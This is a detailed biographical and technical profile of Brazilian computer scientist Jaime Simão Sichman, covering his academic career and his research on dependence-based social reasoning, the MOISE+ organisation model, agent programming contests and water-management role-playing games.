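# Jaime Simão Sichman: career, research on multi-agent systems and public views on AI

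## Education, posts and roles in the research community

Jaime Simão Sichman is a Brazilian computer engineer and a full professor at the Escola Politécnica, the engineering school of the University of São Paulo (USP). He works on multi-agent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how multiple programs interact. He mostly studies how these programs reason about one another and organise themselves, and how they can be used to simulate human societies.

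In this field, an agent is a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on its own to reach goals. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and must coordinate, cooperate or compete. For example, if five colleagues want to meet and each has a calendar program that can read only its owner's diary, no program can arrange the meeting alone. Each has to propose times, respond to the others' proposals and sometimes accept an hour its owner would rather keep free. The system is open if agents can enter or leave at any time and nobody controls it centrally, as when a sixth colleague can join halfway through with a program from another company.

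### Engineering, Grenoble and Rome

Sichman graduated in electrical engineering from the Escola Politécnica in 1984. According to his page on the department's website, he then designed hardware and software at several engineering companies until 1989. His projects included a simulator for the Navy Ministry, automation work for the electricity companies Eletropaulo and CESP, and an emulator for the São Paulo metro, which reproduced the behaviour of another machine so that engineers could run tests without the real equipment.

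Sichman joined the Escola Politécnica as a research assistant in 1988, while still working in industry. He has taught there since, at first digital hardware and software, and later also AI and multi-agent systems. He completed his master's degree in 1991 under Eleri Cardozo, in what researchers then called distributed artificial intelligence. His dissertation, still close to engineering practice, describes a monitoring tool for a software kernel on which several programs could divide a problem among themselves.

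From September 1991 to October 1995 Sichman was a doctoral student in Grenoble, in the MAGMA group, which Yves Demazeau headed at the LIFIA computing laboratory. He did part of the work in Rome, in Cristiano Castelfranchi's team at the psychology institute of Italy's National Research Council. This stay contributed to his thesis on social reasoning, meaning an agent's use of information about other agents to decide what to pursue and with whom. According to *Jaime Simão Sichman*, a profile on the website of the São Paulo state research foundation (FAPESP), he was among the first students to receive a European label for a doctorate in computer engineering, because he did part of the research in a second European country. The Institut National Polytechnique de Grenoble awarded him the degree in 1995. He also did a short postdoctoral stay at Utrecht University.

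### Professor and administrator at USP

Back in São Paulo, Sichman obtained the associate professorship in 2003 with a further thesis, on both social and organisational reasoning. He most likely became a full professor, the highest teaching grade at USP, in 2020 or 2021, and no later than 16 December 2021. Escola Politécnica da USP's *Saudação aos novos professores titulares* (2021) is the text of a greeting to seven new full professors, including Sichman, at a ceremony on that date. He spoke for the seven that evening, in a speech that Escola Politécnica da USP (2021) published, and called them "os titulares da pandemia", the full professors of the pandemic.

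By then he had held administrative posts for more than twenty years. He coordinated the school's international relations committee from 1998 to 2000 and was on the university's information technology coordination team from 2001 to 2006. From 2010 to 2013 he directed the Electronic Computing Centre, the university's central computing service, and in 2015 he co-edited a book on its history, whose title translates as "From the punched card to the cloud". He headed the Department of Computer Engineering and Digital Systems from March 2020 to 2024 and was president of the school's research committee from 2020 to 2023. He said at the ceremony that he had worked as head of department on the school's premises for exactly one week before everything moved online.

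The same speech is one of the few places where Sichman speaks about universities in general. He argued that political attacks on public universities were meant to discredit them so that their funding could be cut. He replied to those who wanted to move funds from higher to basic education that no civil engineer would reinforce a building's foundations by letting the upper floors decay. The comparison suits an audience of engineers, but it leaves open how a government should divide a fixed sum. Drawing on logic and AI, he also distinguished belief from knowledge, which he defined as belief that is both true and justified, and said that millions of social media posts repeating a belief do not turn it into knowledge.

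### The laboratory and the national conference

Sichman's research base at USP is the Laboratório de Técnicas Inteligentes (LTI), the department's AI laboratory. According to Escola Politécnica da USP's *Guia de Laboratorios da Escola Politecnica da USP* (2020), he founded it in 1997 with Anna Helena Reali Costa and Marco Tulio Carvalho de Andrade. He and Reali Costa were still coordinating it in 2020. Its stated purpose is to find efficient ways to solve problems that would take a conventional algorithm a prohibitive amount of computation, and its two declared specialities are machine learning and multi-agent systems. The department also does AI work in a knowledge engineering laboratory and in a data science centre set up with the bank Itaú-Unibanco.

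Sichman wrote a history of academic AI in Brazil with Reali Costa, Leliane Nunes de Barros, Solange Rezende and Hugo Neri. It appeared as a chapter in the 2021 volume *Inteligência Artificial*, edited by Cozman, Plonski and Neri. The chapter largely follows one conference, the Brazilian Symposium on Artificial Intelligence, which first met in Porto Alegre in 1984. The symposium's first eleven meetings, up to 1994, produced 364 papers, mainly on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules. In a second phase, from 1995 to 2012, it published its proceedings in English, met every two years for most of the period and produced 378 full papers. It then merged with the Brazilian neural networks conference. The joint event, now the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, published another 556 papers between 2013 and 2019, with machine learning by far the most common topic.

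Sichman helped bring about the 1995 change in how the proceedings were published. He and a few other Brazilians who were finishing their training abroad approached the publisher Springer-Verlag. Until then, the organisers had printed the proceedings locally. Most universities already received Springer's volumes in their engineering and computing libraries, so the change made Brazilian papers easier for foreign researchers to find. The group also wanted citations to carry more weight when committees judged a researcher's merit.

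Five years later he and Maria Carolina Monard organised a joint meeting of the Brazilian symposium and its Ibero-American counterpart in Atibaia. According to Cozman and colleagues' volume, it was the largest academic AI event held in Brazil up to that time. Seven scientific associations supported it, and the guests included Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Sebastian Thrun, who later became known for his work on self-driving cars at Google. When the two conferences met jointly again in 2006, Sichman chaired the Brazilian programme and Helder Coelho of Lisbon chaired the Ibero-American one. Sichman also coordinated the Brazilian Computer Society's AI committee from 2000 to 2002 and sat on the society's council from 2005 to 2009, according to BrCris' *Prof. Dr. Jaime Simão Sichman*, an older CV in a national research database.

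Multi-agent systems, Sichman's specialism, became a prominent topic at the symposium only in the second phase. They rank fifth among topics over all 28 meetings, with 7.6 per cent of the papers, or roughly a hundred out of 1,298. Machine learning accounts for 29.9 per cent and knowledge representation for 24.6 per cent. The count covers a single conference, however, and Brazilian agent researchers also had their own workshop, WESAAC, whose 2013 meeting Sichman organised.

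The chapter is an insider's account, since its authors ran several of the meetings they describe. It gives no separate history of the LTI, so readers have to infer the laboratory's standing from what its members did: Sichman in 2000 and 2006, and Reali Costa as programme co-chair in 2018. The authors expect that researchers will have to return to symbolic methods and combine them with deep neural networks, because present systems need huge amounts of data where a person may learn from one experience. Much of the work on multi-agent systems at USP belongs to that symbolic tradition, so Sichman has a stake in the prediction.

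### Workshops, AAMAS and what such offices decide

Sichman's clearest institutional contribution abroad is two series of workshops that he founded with other researchers. The first, Multi-Agent-Based Simulation (MABS), began in Paris in 1998. Researchers using this method program individuals, let them interact and watch what happens to the group, instead of writing equations for the group as a whole. Sichman edited the first proceedings with Rosaria Conte and Nigel Gilbert, and helped organise later meetings up to 2019. In the 2021 speech, he gave the example of a team of scientists in the Nordic countries, led by his colleague Frank Dignum, that had simulated different combinations of vaccination, movement restrictions and lockdown to help public officials make decisions during the pandemic.

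The second series, Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems (COIN), deals with the rules and structures that coordinate a group of agents. A norm here is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent can break it. Sichman was one of the eight editors of the first volume of COIN proceedings, published in 2006. MOISE+, the model of agent organisations he developed with Jomi Fred Hübner and Olivier Boissier, addresses the same subject.

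Then there is AAMAS, the main international conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The profile at FAPESP credits Sichman with five offices there:

| Year | Office at AAMAS |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Tutorial chair |
| 2009 | Programme co-chair |
| 2017 | Local organisation chair |
| 2020 | Workshop co-chair |
| 2024 | General co-chair |

From 2018 to 2024 he also sat on the board of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, the body responsible for the conference. The profile's list of posts is self-reported, since its text comes from Lattes, the national database where Brazilian researchers enter their own CVs. However, such posts are public, so a false entry would be easy to expose. He and six other researchers also looked back on the conference's first two decades in *Autonomous agents and multiagent systems* (Endriss, Nowe and colleagues, 2021).

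These positions carry real power in computer science because researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and only some of it in journals. Programme chairs choose the senior reviewers and make the final decision on disputed papers. At a selective conference, this determines which papers enter the literature that year and, at the margin, which doctoral students have a publication when they apply for jobs. General chairs are responsible for the whole event and usually help choose the other officers. The foundation's board handles longer-term questions, such as where the conference will meet and who will lead it.

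Founding a workshop is a different kind of influence, because it gives people with a shared problem a yearly deadline and reviewers who understand the question, often before the main conference has much room for them. COIN gave the study of norms among agents a regular meeting and published proceedings, when it could have remained a scattered interest of people in logic, law and software engineering. Both workshop series had several founders, so it is impossible to say how much of this is due to Sichman personally.

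Sichman is on the editorial boards of five journals, including the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. In 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest international society of computer scientists, named him to its distinguished speakers programme. His older CV, at BrCris, lists 12 doctoral students supervised and more than 160 papers, while the FAPESP page, with data from July 2025, lists 15 doctoral students, 23 master's students and more than 230 papers.

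### The USP–CNRS centre

Sichman's terms as head of department and on the AAMAS foundation's board both ended in 2024. His most prominent post since then is at Transitions, an international research centre that USP and the Centre National de la Recherche Scientifique (CNRS), France's national research organisation, launched in October 2023. *International Research Center CNRS–USP Transitions* (Albrecht, Turra and colleagues, 2026), whose 17 authors include Sichman, describes it as the first CNRS centre of its kind in the Global South. The centre has seven scientific divisions, called "pillars", ranging from immunology to quantum technologies, and researchers from both institutions jointly lead each one. CNRS, USP and FAPESP have together committed more than eight million euros to the centre for 2023–2028.

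The computing pillar is called Techno-Human Systems of the Future, or THUS. The THUS website lists Afonso Ferreira for CNRS and Alfredo Goldman and Sichman for USP as coordinators, as do CNRS slides from March 2025 (CNRS, 2025). Albrecht and colleagues count sixty researchers in the pillar, from computer science, engineering and cognitive psychology. For the whole centre, they report forty joint publications and more than fifteen workshops between 2023 and 2025. These figures come from the people who run the centre and measure only activity, and two years is hardly long enough to tell whether the new structure has improved the science.

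According to THUS, the pillar's programme consists of four projects, on software supply chains, autonomous systems, sustainable megacities and, under the name UNBIAS, intelligent agents based on argumentation and norms. Sichman leads one of the four teams with Serena Villata, who is on the French side. Their project is most probably UNBIAS, since he helped establish its subject with the COIN workshops. He also belongs to a group at USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence that works on combining machine learning with explicit knowledge, led by Fabio Cozman and Sarajane Marques Peres, according to the center's *KEML* list.

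## The doctoral thesis: how agents work out whom they need

Sichman's doctoral thesis, *Du raisonnement social chez les agents* (1995), examines how an agent in an open system can get help with a goal it cannot reach alone. The agent's designer cannot know which other agents will be present or assume that they will be helpful, so the agent itself has to work out who could help and why they would agree. Sichman argues that agents with different skills often need one another, and that an agent can calculate who needs whom from what it knows about the others' goals and abilities.

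Much related work at the time started from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the models Sichman contrasted with his own, all agents had the same abilities and could carry out their plans alone. Other agents mattered mainly because they got in the way, and an agent cooperated to raise its expected gain or to avoid a clash. Sichman and Demazeau illustrated the alternative in their 1995 paper *Exploiting Social Reasoning to Deal with Agency Level Inconsistency*, using the example of a doctoral student who wants to enrol at a university. The student can obtain the forms and fill them in, but the advisor has to sign them. An advisor who wants the student's help in the research team has the same goal and so has a reason to sign.

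The contrast is overstated for game theory in general. Cooperative game theory has long studied coalitions, temporary partnerships whose members achieve more together than separately. But it usually takes the value of each coalition as given, whereas Sichman's mechanism derives the reason for a coalition from what each member can and cannot do.

### Dependence and power

Cristiano Castelfranchi developed the underlying theory in Rome with Rosaria Conte and other colleagues, drawing on social psychology. One agent depends on another when the second can help it reach a goal or prevent it from doing so, which gives the second agent power over the first. Dependence explains why an autonomous agent deals with others at all, and power explains how it gets them to adopt its goals. If two agents need each other for the same goal, their dependence is mutual and they have a reason to cooperate. If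 they need each other for different goals, their dependence is reciprocal and they have a reason to trade. These relations exist whether or not the agents know about them, but they can guide an agent's behaviour only once the agent represents them.

Sichman turned this theory into a mechanism that a program can run. *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks* (Sichman, Conte and colleagues, 1994) presented its core before he finished the thesis, and *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) gives the fullest later account. The Rome group's formal theory had described agents by their goals, actions and resources. Sichman added plans, because without them a program cannot determine which actions a goal requires. He also gave each agent a private record, which may be wrong, of who depends on whom.

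### The mechanism step by step

The mechanism rests on four assumptions:

- **Non-benevolence:** agents decide for themselves whether to help.
- **Sincerity:** agents communicate only what they believe.
- **Self-knowledge:** each agent has complete and correct information about itself, though it can be wrong about others.
- **Consistency:** an agent that detects a contradiction in its beliefs about others revises them.

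Words such as "believe" and "want" refer here to entries in an agent's stored data. The assumptions allow an agent to refuse to help but not to lie to get help. Sichman and Demazeau noted that an agent might gain power by advertising an ability it does not have, and left that case for later work.

Each agent keeps what Sichman calls an external description, which lists the goals, possible actions, resources and plans of every agent it knows. A plan is a sequence of actions and the resources they need. The information comes from messages, perception or the agent's own inferences. The mechanism distinguishes between needing an action and needing a resource. For example, someone who wants a word translated can ask a bilingual colleague to do it, or borrow the colleague's dictionary and interrupt them less. The later steps consider only actions, to keep the model manageable.

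Let G(i) be the goals of agent i, A(i) the actions it can perform and P(i, g) its plans for goal g. Agent i is autonomous for g, in the narrow sense of self-sufficient, if g is in G(i) and at least one plan in P(i, g) uses only actions in A(i). Agent i depends on agent j for g if three conditions hold:

- g is in G(i), and i has at least one plan for it;
- every plan in P(i, g) contains an action outside A(i);
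- at least one of these plans contains an action that is in A(j) but not in A(i).

An agent builds a dependence network by applying these definitions to all its goals. The network is a tree that leads from each goal to its plans, from each plan to the actions the agent cannot perform, and from each of those actions to the agents that can. A plan is feasible if, for each of its actions, some agent in the society can perform it. A goal is achievable if it has at least one feasible plan. The agent chooses the most important achievable goal, then the feasible plan with the lowest cost, and only then looks for a partner.

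Whether it needs one depends on its goal situation, of which there are four. The agent may not have the goal, may have the goal but no plan, may be autonomous for it, or may be dependent. A dependent agent works out how it stands towards each of the others. It starts from its own plans, then checks whether the plans it attributes to the other agent lead to the same conclusion. In effect, it makes a rough simulation of the other's reasoning. Sichman calls a two-way dependence "locally believed" if it follows only from the agent's own plans, and "mutually believed" if it follows from both sets. This gives six dependence situations:

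| Dependence situation | What agent i concludes about agent j | Preference as partner |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually believed mutual dependence | They need each other for the same goal, by both sets of plans | Highest |
| Locally believed mutual dependence | They need each other for the same goal, by i's plans only | Second |
| Mutually believed reciprocal dependence | They need each other for different goals, by both sets of plans | Second |
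| Locally believed reciprocal dependence | They need each other for different goals, by i's plans only | Third |
| Unilateral dependence | i needs j, but j does not need i | Lowest |
| Independence | i does not need j for this goal | Not a candidate |

The ranking is based on two considerations. A partner that wants the same goal need not worry about being cheated, whereas in an exchange one side has to help first and trust the other to return the favour. A partner that already sees the dependence needs no convincing, which saves messages. The considerations conflict if one candidate wants the same goal but does not see the dependence, while another sees it but wants something else, and Sichman's ranking leaves these two unordered.

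The agent that receives a proposal does its own reasoning, and refuses if it does not have the proposed goal or can reach it alone. If it has the goal but no plan, it accepts, because the proposal makes the goal achievable. If it depends on others to reach the goal, it accepts only when the proposer is among the partners it would have chosen.

### A laboratory with five researchers

Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, published a series of runs of a program built on this mechanism. The agents represent five researchers in a computing and electronics laboratory:

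| Agent | Goals | Actions it can perform |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems; write a joint paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation; review a paper on object-oriented programming | Write a section on multi-agent systems; analyse papers on multi-agent systems and object-oriented programming |
| 6 | Write a telecommunications paper; review papers on signal processing and software engineering | Write a telecommunications section; analyse telecommunications papers; typeset |
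| 7 | Write a signal processing paper; review papers on telecommunications and software engineering | Write a signal processing section; analyse signal processing papers; typeset |
| 8 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems | Typeset |
| 9 | Write the joint paper | None |

Agents 8 and 9 have no plans for their goals. Agents 6 and 7 are natural trading partners, since each wants to review a paper in the other's field. Neither can review the software engineering paper, because nobody in the laboratory can analyse it.

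The runs follow agent 5, whose goals are the joint paper (importance 30), the paper on multi-agent systems (20) and the review (10). Both papers have to be typeset in LaTeX, which agent 5 cannot use, and the joint paper also needs a section on social simulation. When agent 5 is alone, it can achieve only the review, so it chooses that goal.

Then agents 6 and 7 arrive, and both can typeset. The paper worth 20 becomes achievable, and agent 5 asks agent 6 for help. Agent 6 refuses "because there is nothing being proposed to me" (the program's output), and agent 7 refuses for the same reason. Agent 5 has no other plan for the paper, so it goes back to the review. A goal therefore counts as achievable if another agent is able to help, even if none is willing. Agent 5 had already classified both relations as unilateral and had nothing to offer, so it could have predicted the refusals by applying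 the recipients' rule before choosing its goal.

The arrival of agent 8 changes the outcome. It can typeset and wants the same paper, but cannot write the section. Agent 5 concludes from its own plans that the two need each other. This is a locally believed mutual dependence, which ranks above the unilateral dependence on agents 6 and 7, so agent 5 now approaches agent 8 first. Agent 8 has no plan of its own for the paper and needs something that agent 5 can supply, so it accepts and the coalition forms.

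The same run shows how weak the technical sense of "depend" is. By Sichman's definition, agent 5 depends on agents 6, 7 and 8 alike, although it needs only one of them to do the typesetting. Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck, two British computer scientists, had raised a related objection when they rewrote the 1994 model in the formal specification language Z. *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks* (1996) points out that, in the model, one agent depends on another whenever the other could possibly help. It proposes to speak of dependence only if every available plan requires the other agent's assistance. This would rule out cases where the agent has a different plan that does not involve the other, but it would not change the result for agent 5, which has only one plan for the paper and three possible typesetters.

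Another of their objections applies less well to the later system. They argued that, on one reading of the 1994 paper, reciprocal dependence requires the reasoning agent to have both goals itself, which would exclude an ordinary trade. In the laboratory, agents can store plans for goals they do not have. Agent 6 has a plan for reviewing a telecommunications paper but no goal of reviewing one, and the plan is enough for it to work out what it can offer agent 7.

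### How a refusal can correct a belief

In the last run, agents 6, 7 and 8 have left and agent 9 has arrived. The user makes agent 5 infer, wrongly, that agent 9 can write the social simulation section and typeset. The joint paper worth 30 now seems achievable, and since agent 9 has the same goal, agent 5 proposes a coalition. Agent 9 refuses, replying that it cannot write the section. Agent 5 deletes that false entry and, after considering its other options, ends up with the review worth 10 again. Because the reply corrects only the action agent 5 had asked for, the false entry about typesetting is still in agent 5's records when the published exchange ends.

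Agent 5 trusts agent 9's reply over its own inference because of the assumptions of sincerity and self-knowledge. An agent that never lies and knows itself perfectly is the best source of information about itself. After that, an agent prefers its own inferences, then its own perceptions, and finally what third parties tell it. Sichman and Demazeau illustrated a reason for distrusting third parties in their 1995 paper. Mike wants to translate a book with Aldo, and John tells Mike that Aldo does not speak Portuguese, but John may be a competitor who wants to translate the book himself. Aldo could also lie about himself, and only the sincerity assumption rules this out. Sichman acknowledged that the rule would have to change if agents could cheat.

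The 1995 paper also contains a more general result about agents who reach different conclusions. Suppose Mike concludes that he and Aldo need each other for the same goal, and that both men's plans show this. If Aldo applies the same rules and does not reach that conclusion, their information about each other must differ. In the example, a French book has to be translated into Portuguese. Mike offers to translate it into English and expects Aldo to do the rest. Aldo does not speak Portuguese, so he finds that he needs Mike but has nothing to offer him. By comparing this with Mike's proposal, he can tell that Mike wrongly believes he speaks Portuguese.

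To match errors to pairs of conclusions, Sichman and Demazeau worked through several examples of each combination and kept the errors that appeared in all of them. Some errors may never be detected. For example, an agent may not know that another could help it, while the other can reach the goal alone. Neither then has a reason to make a proposal, and without one there is nothing to compare. The mechanism is therefore better at correcting an agent's mistaken belief that another can help it than at revealing help it doesn't know about.

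d'Inverno and Luck considered the treatment of beliefs too generous in another respect. The 1994 version assumed that any two agents have identical information about each other. The 1995 paper dropped this, but for its detailed analysis of errors it still assumed that both agents have the same plans and know it. An autonomous agent, they objected, can only infer another's plans from its behaviour. The objection is sound as far as that analysis goes, but agent 5's correction does not depend on shared plans, since agent 9 has none.

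### Tests and extensions

The DEPINT runs show that the program does what the definitions require, but not that agents with this mechanism achieve more than agents without it. Sichman chose the researchers, their goals and the order in which they arrived, and did not run a rival method on the same case. The user typed in what agents perceived and inferred, and decided which agents could make proposals. Coalitions had at most two members, and the program could not handle competing proposals. Sichman stated these simplifications in the paper.

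The obvious alternative was the contract net, a 1980 protocol in which an agent announces a task, collects bids and awards the task to one of the bidders. Sichman argued that his agents need fewer messages because each introduces itself to everyone only once and afterwards contacts only promising partners. Ito and Sichman (2000) compared the two approaches in *Dependence based coalitions and contract net*, which Sichman and Demazeau later cited for results on the volume of communication. The number of messages an agent saves must depend on how long it stays and how often it needs help. In a society of n agents, a newcomer to DEPINT sends n − 1 introductions and receives as many replies before asking for help. If it asks once and leaves, it may save no messages over a single call for bids. The saving grows with each further request, provided that the stored information remains accurate.

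Later work first removed the limit of two partners. In *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning*, David, Sichman and Coelho (2001) extended the mechanism to coalitions with several partners, using airlines as an example. One airline wants to offer a route from Paris to Sydney via Lisbon, Macau and Hong Kong, but flies only the leg to Lisbon. A second airline flies the next two legs and a third flies the last. The first airline can offer the second its Paris–Moscow flight, which the second needs for a route from Lisbon to Moscow, but the first has nothing that the third needs.

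When an agent has several possible partners and several possible offers, ranking the dependence situations is no longer enough to choose between them. David and colleagues therefore made utility, the worth of a goal weighed against the cost of the actions, part of the choice of partners as well. DEPINT had used utility only to choose goals and plans. Their preliminary simulations suggested that different dependence structures lead to different patterns of proposals, but left it unclear how an agent should order the two criteria, dependence and utility.

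Sichman and Conte (2002), in *Dependence graphs*, extended the two-party theory to dependence among many agents and between groups. Lau, Singh and Tan (2015), in *A review on dependence graph in social reasoning mechanism*, surveyed the work that followed, discussed the drawbacks of such graphs and proposed remedies. Bikakis and Caire also started from dependence relations, but computed all potential coalitions, whereas a DEPINT agent tries one partner after another.

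The way the 1994 model represents plans is another limitation. d'Inverno and Luck noted that it has no joint actions, so it cannot represent two agents lifting a table together. Morgado and Gaspar (2000), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based on a New Approach for Coalition Formation*, objected that an agent needs a plan that specifies every action and makes a separate agreement for each action it delegates, so it cannot compare whole coalitions. If one agreement fails after the agent has concluded the others, the model does not specify what the agent should do about them.

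Sichman kept the reasoning this narrow for a practical reason: an agent that also considered whom its partners depend on, and whom those agents depend on in turn, would face a rapidly growing number of combinations. In Morgado and Gaspar's solution, an agent delegates a whole activity to a partner, which adopts it as a goal and forms its own coalition if necessary. In their simulation, a database organisation wants to build a decision support system and delegates the data mining to a representative of an artificial intelligence community. The representative then finds specialists in machine learning and neural networks, whom the database organisation never has to contact. This reduces both the reasoning and the number of messages, but the first agent now relies on agreements that it cannot see. Morgado and Gaspar left for future work the question of what happens when one of these nested agreements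 fails.

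## Research at USP on organisations and norms for agents

In Sichman's thesis, agents form temporary coalitions through their own reasoning. He later studied groups with a lasting structure, in which a designer or the agents themselves define who does what, and newcomers can join and then obey or break the existing rules. A 1998 paper with Mahdi Hannoun, Olivier Boissier and Claudette Sayettat connects the two subjects. It applied the idea of dependence to roles instead of individual agents, as a step towards detecting inconsistencies in an organisation.

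In *Modelos organizacionais* (2003), a tutorial for students, Hübner and Sichman asked how a system can reach a global goal if its agents are autonomous. Their examples of organisation were a desk, an anthill, a cell and a football team. In *Letter from the Guest Editors* (2005), Sichman, Dignum and Castelfranchi adopted a broad definition of an organisation as a set of constraints that a group of agents accepts to reach its goals more easily. An agent that belongs to an organisation therefore gives up some of its autonomy.

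Sichman's work on organisations combines a structure set by a designer with agents that can read it. These agents can use the rules to predict what others will do, and can also consider whether to follow them. In many engineered systems, the designer builds the structure into the programs, which have no description of it. Structures can also arise without a designer. Ants in a colony produce a pattern with no written plan or knowledge of the result, while agents in a coalition reason about the structure they build.

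### The MOISE+ model

An organisation model is an explicit description of the roles, shared goals and duties that structure a group of agents. In *MOISE* (2000), Hannoun, Boissier, Sichman and a fourth colleague proposed a model based on roles, links between roles, and groups. They illustrated it with the administration of a master's programme in which software assistants took part. The model had no explicit plan for the group as a whole, and it tied the group's structure closely to how the group worked.

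Jomi Fred Hübner, then a doctoral student at USP, set out to fix this with Sichman and Boissier, who worked in Saint-Étienne. *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2002) presents the result, MOISE+. They argued that a group needs both a structure of roles and a store of plans. If it has only plans, the organisation gives its agents no guidance when none of the plans can be carried out. If it has only roles, the agents have to work out a new plan each time they act together, and good plans are not kept. MOISE+ describes roles and plans separately and connects them through a third, "deontic" part, which concerns duties and permissions. Their example is a football team of software agents.

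The structural part defines roles, links and groups. A role is a set of constraints that an agent accepts when it enters a group. Roles can inherit from one another, as classes do in object-oriented programming. For example, an attacker is a kind of player, so the rules for players also apply to attackers. Links define what an agent in one role may do towards agents in another. An acquaintance link allows it to keep information about them, a communication link allows it to send them messages, and an authority link allows it to control them. Authority includes communication, which includes acquaintance. The coach has authority over players, including attackers. The players have only an acquaintance link to the coach, so they may store information about the coach but have no permission to start a conversation.

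Groups determine how many agents play each role and which roles one agent can combine. Two roles are incompatible unless the designer states otherwise. The team needs one defence group, one attack group, one leader and one or two coaches. Its leader may also play as a back in the defence group or as a midfielder in the attack group.

The functional part breaks a shared goal into a tree of smaller goals, which Hübner and colleagues call a social scheme. A plan can put goals in sequence, have agents choose exactly one, or let them pursue several in parallel. In a football example, the team has to get the ball into midfield, then into the attacking area, and then kick it at the opponent's goal to score. To get it into midfield, a teammate first has to have the ball in defence and then pass it to the left or right midfielder. Later, one agent controls the ball in midfield while an attacker moves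 into a good position.

Each plan also has a success rate, which the system updates with experience, because completing a plan's subgoals does not always achieve its main goal. In the example, the rates are 0.7 for reaching midfield, 0.9 for reaching the attacking area, 0.5 for the shot and 0.8 for the overall plan. If these were independent and the team never retried a step, it would score in about a quarter of the attacks in which it completed all the lowest-level goals (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.25).

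The scheme groups the goals into missions, and an agent that accepts a mission commits to all the goals in it. For example, one mission is to control the ball on the left of midfield and pass it to the left attacker. The agent with this mission waits until the ball reaches midfield, because getting it there is an earlier goal in the sequence.

Up to this point the roles say nothing about scoring and the missions say nothing about who should take them. The deontic part makes the connection:

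| Role | Mission | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper | Score a goal (the root of the tree) | Permitted |
| Goalkeeper and backs | Get the ball out of defence to a midfielder | Obligatory |
| Leader | Get the ball into the attacking area | Obligatory |
| Midfielders | Control the ball on the left or right and pass it to the attacker on that side | Obligatory |
| Attackers | Take up a position on the left or right and shoot | Obligatory |

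The goalkeeper can start the scheme because it has permission for the root mission. Once the scheme has started, the other agents are obliged to take their missions. In the thesis, an agent had power over another because the other needed it. In MOISE+, an agent can also have power because of its role, even over agents that do not need it for their own goals.

The example leaves some coordination to the agents. Every midfielder has a duty to take both the left-hand and the right-hand mission, but each mission has room for only one agent, so two midfielders have to decide between themselves who plays on which side. The model also lets a designer restrict a duty to certain times, such as Sunday afternoons, and rank missions by priority, for example by putting an attack ahead of a substitution.

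### What the separation gains and costs

The main benefit is that a designer can change one part without rewriting the others. For example, a team that wants a new way of attacking can replace the scheme and adjust the table of duties, but keep its roles, groups and lines of authority. Agents can also reason about each other's positions and commitments.

The drawback, which Hübner and colleagues acknowledged, is rigidity. If the environment changes, the permitted behaviour may no longer serve the group's purpose, and the group has to reorganise. The separation makes a change easier to carry out, but somebody still has to work out what went wrong and choose a better arrangement. Hübner wrote his 2003 doctoral thesis at USP on reorganisation, and the three returned to the subject in a joint paper the following year.

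The 2002 paper presented the advantage of combining structure and plans as a hypothesis. It showed that the model can describe a football team and reported that it had also been used to describe a business-to-business case. It did not compare the performance of agents with and without MOISE+, or cover how an agent decides whether to obey. The S-MOISE+ software later put the specification into operation. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) explains that such an infrastructure can use regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible, or enforcement, which leaves the action possible and responds afterwards.

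### Programming contests and water games

The group tried out organised teams of agents on a common task in international programming contests. In 2009 Hübner, Sichman and five colleagues described a team of cowboy agents that combined MOISE+ with Jason, a language for programming agents, and CArtAgO, a tool for programming their environment. In 2011 Sichman and two undergraduates, Gustavo Pacianotto Gouveia and Ricardo Hahn Pereira, described another herding team, the USP Farmers. For the 2012 and 2013 contests, Mariana Ramos Franco and Sichman developed teams for "Agents on Mars", in which groups of agents compete for valuable areas of a map. They used JaCaMo, a platform that combines Jason, CArtAgO and MOISE+.

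A contest result alone is weak evidence for an organisation model, because a team can also win through faster code or better tactics. Franco and Sichman's 2014 study came closer to a test. They wrote several organisations for the Mars task, ran them in the same set of environments and compared their performance across different environmental patterns. In 2016, they and Gustavo de Campos extended the work to how such patterns relate to team composition. Comparing organisations in this way suits the problem better than searching for a single best one, since an arrangement that works on one map may do badly on another.

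JogoMan, a prototype from 2005, combined agent-based simulation with a role-playing game about water management in which people took some of the roles. Sichman developed it with Diana Adamatti, Raphaèle Ducrot and others as part of the Negowat project around São Paulo. In games of this kind, participants play the parties to a dispute over land and water, and a simulation calculates how their decisions affect the shared resource. The players see the results and negotiate again. Researchers can thus study bargaining that would be hard to program.

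Adamatti, Sichman and Helder Coelho then built Vip-JogoMan, a prototype of the game with virtual players, which are programs that take a human participant's place. They analysed it in a 2009 article. Virtual players are useful when too few people are available to fill every role, but they also change the experiment, because the bargaining depends partly on strategies the researchers programmed. Two further games, AguAloca and Teraguas, dealt with the Alto Tietê, the upper basin of the river that runs through São Paulo. Ducrot, Sichman and their colleagues used them for companion modelling, in which researchers develop models together with the people concerned. Such a game succeeds if it helps those people understand and negotiate a real dispute, which is harder to measure than a score in a contest.

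### Choosing a way to a goal

A MOISE+ scheme can specify an agent's goal without specifying how to achieve it. A goal at the lowest level of the tree may stand for either a single fixed action or a result that the agent has to plan for itself, and the scheme does not show which. In 2017, Maia and Sichman proposed making this distinction explicit in *Extending the MOISE model with adjustable autonomy*. A "plan-goal" specifies a sequence of actions that the agent has to follow. A "state-goal" describes only the state of the world that the organisation requires, and the agent chooses how to bring it about.

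They also distinguished operational roles, in which agents receive only plan-goals, from management roles, in which agents can receive both types of goal. The organisation can adjust the autonomy of an agent in a management role by changing the type of goal it sends. This is planning autonomy, which is narrower than the freedom to choose one's own goals or to disobey.

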